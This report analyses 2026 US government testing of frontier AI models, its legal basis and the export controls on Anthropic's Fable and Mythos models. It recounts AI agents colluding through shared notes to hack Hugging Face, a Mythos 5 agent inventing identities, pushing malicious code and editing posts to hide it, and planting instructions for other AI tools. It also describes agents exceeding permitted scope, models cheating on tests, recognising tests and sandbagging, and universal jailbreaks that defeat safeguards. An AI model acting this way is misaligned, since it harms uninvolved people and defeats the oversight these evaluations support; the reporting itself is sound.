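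Axios reported that, under the framework, models would stay in high-security environments, detailed logs would record who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. These protections resemble the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries, such as temporary accounts that shut off automatically and rules that let each person see only what their job requires. Limits on access make a leak less likely, and logs can help investigators find one afterwards. Both become harder to manage as more people take part, and Axios reported that officials from several parts of the administration would review the models.

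Axios's account does not make clear whose employees would face limits. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government tested it. It could equally mean government employees. That reading fits better with the order, which ties its insider protections to the government's access, and with the other two measures, which are normal duties for anyone keeping someone else's secrets. Nolan's reading would make the review a much greater burden for developers, because their engineers would lose full use of their best model for up to a month.

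It is also unclear where the high-security environments are. The government might hold copies of the weights, or it might only require developers to secure their own servers.

### The law on company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act is one of two federal statutes that protect company secrets held by officials. Under the Act, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's rule can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make the rule and the agency followed the proper procedure. The unpublished August framework would probably fail that test, so officials could not safely rely on it to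 pass one company's secrets to another.

The Act only partly protects developers. The Court held in the same case that companies can't sue under it, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. The Act punishes employees who disclose secrets, so it offers little protection if a hacker steals the weights from a poorly defended government server. It also doesn't clearly cover the staff of ordinary contractors, so agencies would need to have them sign nondisclosure agreements.

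The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a rival developer, request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers of closed models normally keep their weights private, and a written promise from the agency to do the same would provide the assurance. The exemption only permits agencies to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids them to release information that the exemption covers.

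Information that officials produce themselves has less protection. The fourth exemption covers a government report on a model mainly where the report would reveal something the company supplied. Officials could still withhold results from the secret benchmark under the exemption for classified information. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the agency has prompts, answers and notes, but no weights for anyone to request.

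The fourth exemption also doesn't apply well to rules that the government itself writes. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records about the review process and received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Protecting company secrets could justify withholding only parts of those pages, though officials may have other grounds for keeping them secret.

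Neither statute requires the government to return or delete a model when the access period ends. A developer would need to put that requirement in its access agreement, along with a remedy if officials violate it. The Constitution's protection of property might also entitle the developer to compensation if officials exposed its secrets.

### Models already in use inside the company

By the time a developer plans a release, its staff may have been using the model for weeks or months. Anthropic reported that before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had helped its engineers move software to new systems in ways that would otherwise have been infeasible. The models had also taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check each step.

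While a model is used only inside the company that developed it, fewer people can misuse it, and the company can shut it down at any time. But engineers may give the model access that no customer would have, such as to the company's code and research computers, and may run it without the safeguards meant for the public. A review tied to release does not cover this period unless the company volunteers for an earlier one.

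OpenAI's models were at this stage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton traced the origins of the break-in to early May, according to an account that Nolan summarised. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, were struggling to complete security tasks in tests involving an unreleased model. They began leaving notes for one another in one of the company's software repositories. Over time the notes became a kind of message board, where agents shared partial attack methods and divided up the work.

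The 17,600 hacking actions that Mitchell reported took place over five days, an average of more than two a minute. Nobody could check that many by hand, so stopping such an attack early would take automatic monitoring inside the company. Government testers might not have found this behaviour even if they had received the model in May. They would have needed to run many agents together for weeks and give them somewhere to leave notes. A short test of a single agent would probably have missed it.

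Some of these incidents happen without an escape. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside firm, set up a security test incorrectly and left the model with internet access. Nolan reported that Irregular described Anthropic's incident a week earlier as the same type of mistake. Sharing unreleased models more widely could therefore create some of the risk it is meant to reduce, because each new group of testers has to build its own secure environment.

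The government could ask for access when a developer first lets its staff use a model widely, instead of waiting until release. Testers would then see the model while it was doing real work. But an early version may change every few weeks, so test results would go out of date quickly, and each new version sent outside the company could leak. Testers could reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's own systems.

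Reporting incidents would be less intrusive. According to Axios, the August framework has no process for companies to tell the public about harm their models cause before release, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face either. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A report can warn other developers whose agents have access to similar systems, though only after the first break-in.

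Under the order as it stands, developers could also ask officials whether a model is covered when they first start using it internally. The government would then know about the model long before the 30 days began.

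## What government testers do and what they have found

Government testers try to find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to get past. Officials need both answers because a model that is very good at hacking may be fit for release if almost nobody can get it to hack, and weak safeguards matter less on a model that hacks badly.

The NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so most of the public evidence about government testing comes from UK AISI and CAISI.

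### How testers measure a model

Question sets take the least effort to run. Testers put several hundred expert questions to a model, and software marks the answers within hours. A good score shows knowledge, but a model that can explain a security flaw may still be unable to exploit it. Testers therefore also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which they hide a short string of text inside a deliberately vulnerable system and the model has to break in to read it. Each challenge usually tests one skill. Testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines where the model has to link dozens of steps as a real intruder would. Even when the model fails, testers can see how far it got.

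For dangers such as biological weapons, testers can run a trial to measure whether a model helps novices. They give the model to a random half of the volunteers, give the other half only ordinary internet search, and compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 35 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27. With the same success rates but only 20 people in each group, the interval would include zero, so the testers couldn't rule out that the model made no difference. Recruiting and testing enough people is hard to do within a 30-day review window.

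Experts test safeguards by trying to defeat them, mostly by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, explains that a serious cyber attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new trick for each exchange, rather than one universal jailbreak, would soon get stuck. If each trick worked 90% of the time, for example, 50 in a row would work only about 0.5% of the time.

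### The first joint tests

UK AISI began in November 2023 with a plan to test models before and after release, as set out in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart, now CAISI. UK AISI published their joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

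Claude did far better than other models in biological research and engineering, according to the business magazine Raconteur, but the testers found several ways to jailbreak it. UK AISI also tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks. It found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts, and every model could be jailbroken.

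By September 2025 UK AISI was working with Anthropic and OpenAI, on a voluntary basis, to improve the security of their models.

### Hacking ability in 2026

UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it. The testers gave the model network access and told it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

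The harder test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A well-run company's network would have been harder to attack than the test range, which had no human defenders and little defensive software. The model also wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

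OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it averaged 71.4% on expert tasks in a later comparison, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. UK AISI later published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming the attempts were independent.

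| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

One success shows that a model can finish the range, but ten attempts are too few to rank models whose intervals overlap this much. The newer version of Mythos Preview stood out more clearly on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It was the first model to finish that range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

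CAISI's recent public evaluations mostly cover Chinese open-weight models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick ones that suited a conclusion. The model looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but trailed them on CAISI's. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

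UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These results are relevant to the August framework's exemption for open-weight models.

The public knows much less about what CAISI has found in unreleased American models. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer. Senator Ted Budd responded to press reports of the halt in a letter of 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Budd, 2026). The halt was either partial or short, because CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes financial figures from 17 July, and its joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also came out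 that month.

### How well safeguards held

UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, The Decoder reported.

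For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI information that an ordinary attacker would not have. Testers could read the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for dangerous content, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round before launch, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the July launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

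OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), had produced a more reassuring result. The best jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, the hacking benchmark, despite the safeguards. After OpenAI made changes, that jailbreak no longer let the model solve any of them. But this result covers only one known attack, and UK AISI kept finding others.

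Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial hacking prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement.

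### When a test reached real people

The 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded in July 2026 happened during a comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, and agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

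That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to pick up. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet domain records happened to match. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

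UK AISI had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, so the agents did not escape. It had also turned off the hacking filters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. UK AISI accepted part of this criticism. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also went outside the permitted scope in some runs with correct instructions.

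The actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not detect them until 28 July, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. With it, they might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

UK AISI couldn't tell when the agents knew they were acting in the real world and when they thought the people were part of the exercise, though the difference would have mattered little to the maintainer who received the code.

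A second testing organisation reported similar behaviour on the day UK AISI disclosed the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI said the second tester, Irregular, had intended to keep its tests off the internet. UK AISI has since required staff to justify internet access for each test and started building live monitoring. OpenAI planned to give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations.

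UK AISI also recreated the situation to test GPT-6 Astra. Other AI models simulated every website and tool, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra carried out attacks of this kind in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

OpenAI's tests had suggested Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. In one difficult hacking exercise, Astra never attacked an off-limits server, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 59.6% of cases. Yet UK AISI found that Astra conducted unauthorised attacks on open-source projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. An outside test can find a weakness that the developer's own tests miss, even when both examine similar behaviour.

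### Why a tested model may still be dangerous

Tests give stronger grounds for holding a model back than for releasing it. If a model breaks into a network during a test, testers know it can, but if it fails, the reason may only be that they didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a system can do.

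Test scores depend heavily on how much computing testers allow. UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro one million tokens on its capture-the-flag set. CAISI weights its tokens and used different tasks, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable, but an attacker with more money could clearly get more out of a model than a tester on a small budget. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring a model at several budgets and publishing all the scores. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, officials know that the final score understates what the model can do.

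Scores can also be too high because models cheat. When UK AISI checked five models for cheating in its hacking tests, all of them sometimes used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Testers have to read the record of each run to find out whether the model solved the problem or bypassed it.

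A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and found that it expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI told it to. This shows that the model can hide an ability, but not that it would do so without being told.

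It is hard to disguise a test completely. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed environment, but the agent still worked out the organisation's name and identified one of its staff.

OpenAI tried to account for test awareness in its own results. In simulated coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only cases where neither model's written reasoning mentioned a test. So awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement. But they may have noticed other tests without writing it down, and Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Access to a model's internal workings could help testers look for signs of unwritten awareness.

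A model that takes over the network in a cyber range has shown that it can do so, even if it recognized that it was being tested. But such recognition casts doubt on failures, which might be deliberate, and on tests of how a model tends to behave.

Even an accurate result applies only to the version tested. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished a range that the April version could not, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a safeguard configuration that UK AISI had not been able to check. A developer can address this by asking testers to repeat a short set of tests on the final version. OpenAI did something similar internally when it tried known jailbreaks on Astra. Repeating tests takes much less time than a new evaluation, but the developer has to finish the model a few days before launch and make no further changes.

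Attackers, however, have as long as they like after launch. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the system that monitors GPT-5.6 for misuse caught 80.6% of the hacking cases, leaving the rest for other safeguards to stop. A jailbreak reported after release also led to the export controls of June 2026. It therefore makes sense to report how long experts took to defeat the safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, and not only whether they could. Safeguards that take experts six hours to defeat offer little protection against a determined group, but they may deter a casual user.

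### Staff, money and computing

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a government technology loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

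The computing for tests can also be expensive. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost about $1 million. That is 7% of CAISI's yearly funding, and the search was only one part of the testing of one family of models.

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. IFP estimated that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration's AI plan assigns to CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI legislation, said CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026)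 reported.

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't publish, but the gap is unsurprising given the difference in resources. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

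The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people or computers it has assigned to testing models. The NSA knows how real attackers work, while CAISI has AI specialists, such as the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and existing relationships with the developers. If the two agencies don't share their work, a developer may have to support two sets of tests in the same month, and neither team will have all the relevant expertise. Budd urged the administration to let them work together.

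The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a third group of testers, the research centres the government funds through long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The memo acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost. With a window of at most 30 days, the centres would need to have their tests ready before a model arrived.

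## How export controls gave the request force

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On the same day it gave the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department used export law, rather than the order, to bar Anthropic from giving either version to foreign nationals without a licence.

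Anthropic gave the US government early access to Fable, but the government later directed the company to suspend access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

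### Eighteen days in June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. Guessing would have been risky because Commerce had threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

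The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Other companies had also warned of jailbreaks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

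The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

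Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model in either of its two statements. Both accounts could be true. Officials may have made an urgent request by telephone, and Anthropic may have been unwilling to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people based on a verbal description.

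Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask when officials had first raised their concern and through what channel. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

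It is also hard to judge how serious the jailbreak was, because most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic. The company reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, attackers could get the same help from other models when Fable was blocked. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and its statement of 12 June had described only minor, known flaws, without mentioning the exploit code. The law firm Mayer Brown cited public reports that the jailbreak gave access to abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce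 Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. This removed a side effect of the first letter, which Rozenshtein had warned might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

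Semafor also reported a worry in Washington that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Links to China are a more common reason for an export control than a jailbreak of a consumer product.

Fable stayed offline for a few more days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable back on 1 July.

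### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic. The company had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In a letter four days earlier, he had also credited Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

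Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It will also set up joint research teams, provide computing power for government tests, and work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

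These promises go further than the request in Executive Order 14409, which does not mention staff or computing power. They also leave more to Anthropic's discretion, because the company set no minimum period of access and did not say who decides when a model advances the frontier. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it announced the expanded commitments on the day Commerce lifted the controls. Commerce could respond to a broken promise with another letter, so these commitments carry more weight than an ordinary corporate pledge.

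Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches Fable's conversations and blocks dangerous ones, to stop the technique that Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. But Fable now refuses harmless programming requests more often, and these go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

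Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, the new classifier only partly explains why Fable was judged too dangerous for foreigners on 12 June but safe on 30 June.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rank jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. But it might score high on the other two, because it mostly involved asking Fable to fix some code. So officials and the company could have used the same scale and still disagreed about whether to act.

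### The legal mechanism

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, it can require a company to get a licence for a named export by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new rules normally require. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreign national.

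Commerce cited two sources of authority. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a rule about military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets Commerce require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to a military-intelligence end use in China, Russia, Venezuela or another listed country. Such an end use means building, running or repairing certain military equipment to support a foreign military's intelligence service.

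A model that is very good at hacking could plausibly help such a service, and Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis. But the rule concerns listed countries, and the letter also barred people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Britain, from using Fable. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agent can easily pose as a British nurse online. But it could have started by having Anthropic block users in the listed countries, which would have been far easier than checking passports.

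Officials must review licence applications under this rule with a "presumption of denial", so Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence and needed Commerce to drop the requirement. Lutnick did that, first for the approved organisations and then for everyone.

The other source was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, several agencies first identify the technology together, through a process that includes public notice and comment. The Secretary of Commerce then controls that technology, and can use "interim controls", such as a letter to one company. The four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through the identification process for Fable and Mythos and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. The statute allows even interim controls only on technology that agencies have already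 identified, although Commerce could argue that such controls would be pointless if it had to finish a slow public process first.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the letter also depends on what counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the term to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the country. The second is called a "deemed export", and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers an engineer on a temporary visa but not one with a green card.

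The model's weights fit these definitions best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and a foreign engineer who works with them directly probably receives technology. Ordinary users receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Commerce's earlier rulings mostly support the view that giving a foreign person access to Fable isn't an export. Under the rules of its Bureau of Industry and Security, a "release" requires a foreign person to inspect something that reveals technology or source code, or to receive either in a spoken or written exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access is not enough. Fable users never see the model's weights, design or source code.

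The bureau had also dealt with cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that supplying computing power was a service outside the export rules, and that the supplier did not need to ask about customers' nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this to programs that customers use online without downloading them. The bureau concluded that there was "no export of software", even when the user was abroad.

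These opinions leave Commerce some room. The 2014 opinion added that there "may be export of technology" in the same situation. In the 2009 case, the customer supplied both the data and the program, so the supplier returned only the results of the customer's own work. A model, however, can return information the user never had, including instructions for breaking into a computer.

Rozenshtein bases the government's case on those answers. Export law treats information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as "technology." If equipment for cyber attacks is a controlled item, an answer explaining how to use it could be technology, and Anthropic plainly transmits the answer. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but not on harmless ones, such as a recipe that Fable writes for someone in Toronto. The letter named the two models, not particular answers, and Mayer Brown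 notes that Commerce did not identify the controlled items for which the models were necessary. To justify banning all access, Commerce would have to argue that Fable's safeguards couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was also at issue in the disagreement over the jailbreak.

Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A foreign user who collects enough answers might gradually obtain the technology this way. Anthropic has frequently warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have used distillation to extract abilities from its models.

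Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from object code with much effort, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of extracting a model's abilities shouldn't count as a release. The comparison works for foreigners in the United States, but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that it never sends the program anywhere.

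Distillation also takes many questions, usually from coordinated accounts. The risk of it could justify limits on heavy automated use by foreign laboratories, but it is a weak reason to stop one Canadian employee from using a model to draft a contract. Commerce had also acted in response to a jailbreak, which is a different problem from distillation.

The table compares four uses of a model under these rules.

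| Use | How it might be an export | Main difficulty for Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in California works with the weights | Deemed export of technology | Showing that export law controls these weights |
| A foreign student in Boston asks Fable a question | Deemed export | The student sees no source code or weights |
| A user in Paris asks Fable a question | Sending an item abroad | Only the answer leaves the country |
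| A laboratory abroad trains a rival on Fable's answers | Gradual transfer of the technology | No single answer reveals the model |

Anthropic might also try an exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible way to avoid the controls. The exception fits Fable badly because, although many people could use the model, nobody could download it or pass it on. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The company would also have trouble arguing both that users never receive the model and that it has published the model to them.

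A related protection for "informational materials", such as books and films, may help Anthropic more. Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit on sanctions with no equivalent in the export regulations. But section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using section 4817 to control technology that the protection covers. If Fable's answers count as informational materials, Commerce would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule instead.

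In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill suggests that its supporters doubted Commerce already had that power, though courts usually give little weight to unfinished legislation when they interpret an older statute.

Commerce had a rule on model weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but the law firm Pillsbury advised clients that it remained in effect, although Commerce had said it would not enforce it. Relying on the rule in June 2026 would have been awkward for an administration that had condemned it. The rule also covers weights, so it would not have settled the question of online access.

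The government's case was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary users, the people most affected. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

### Legion LegalTech goes to court

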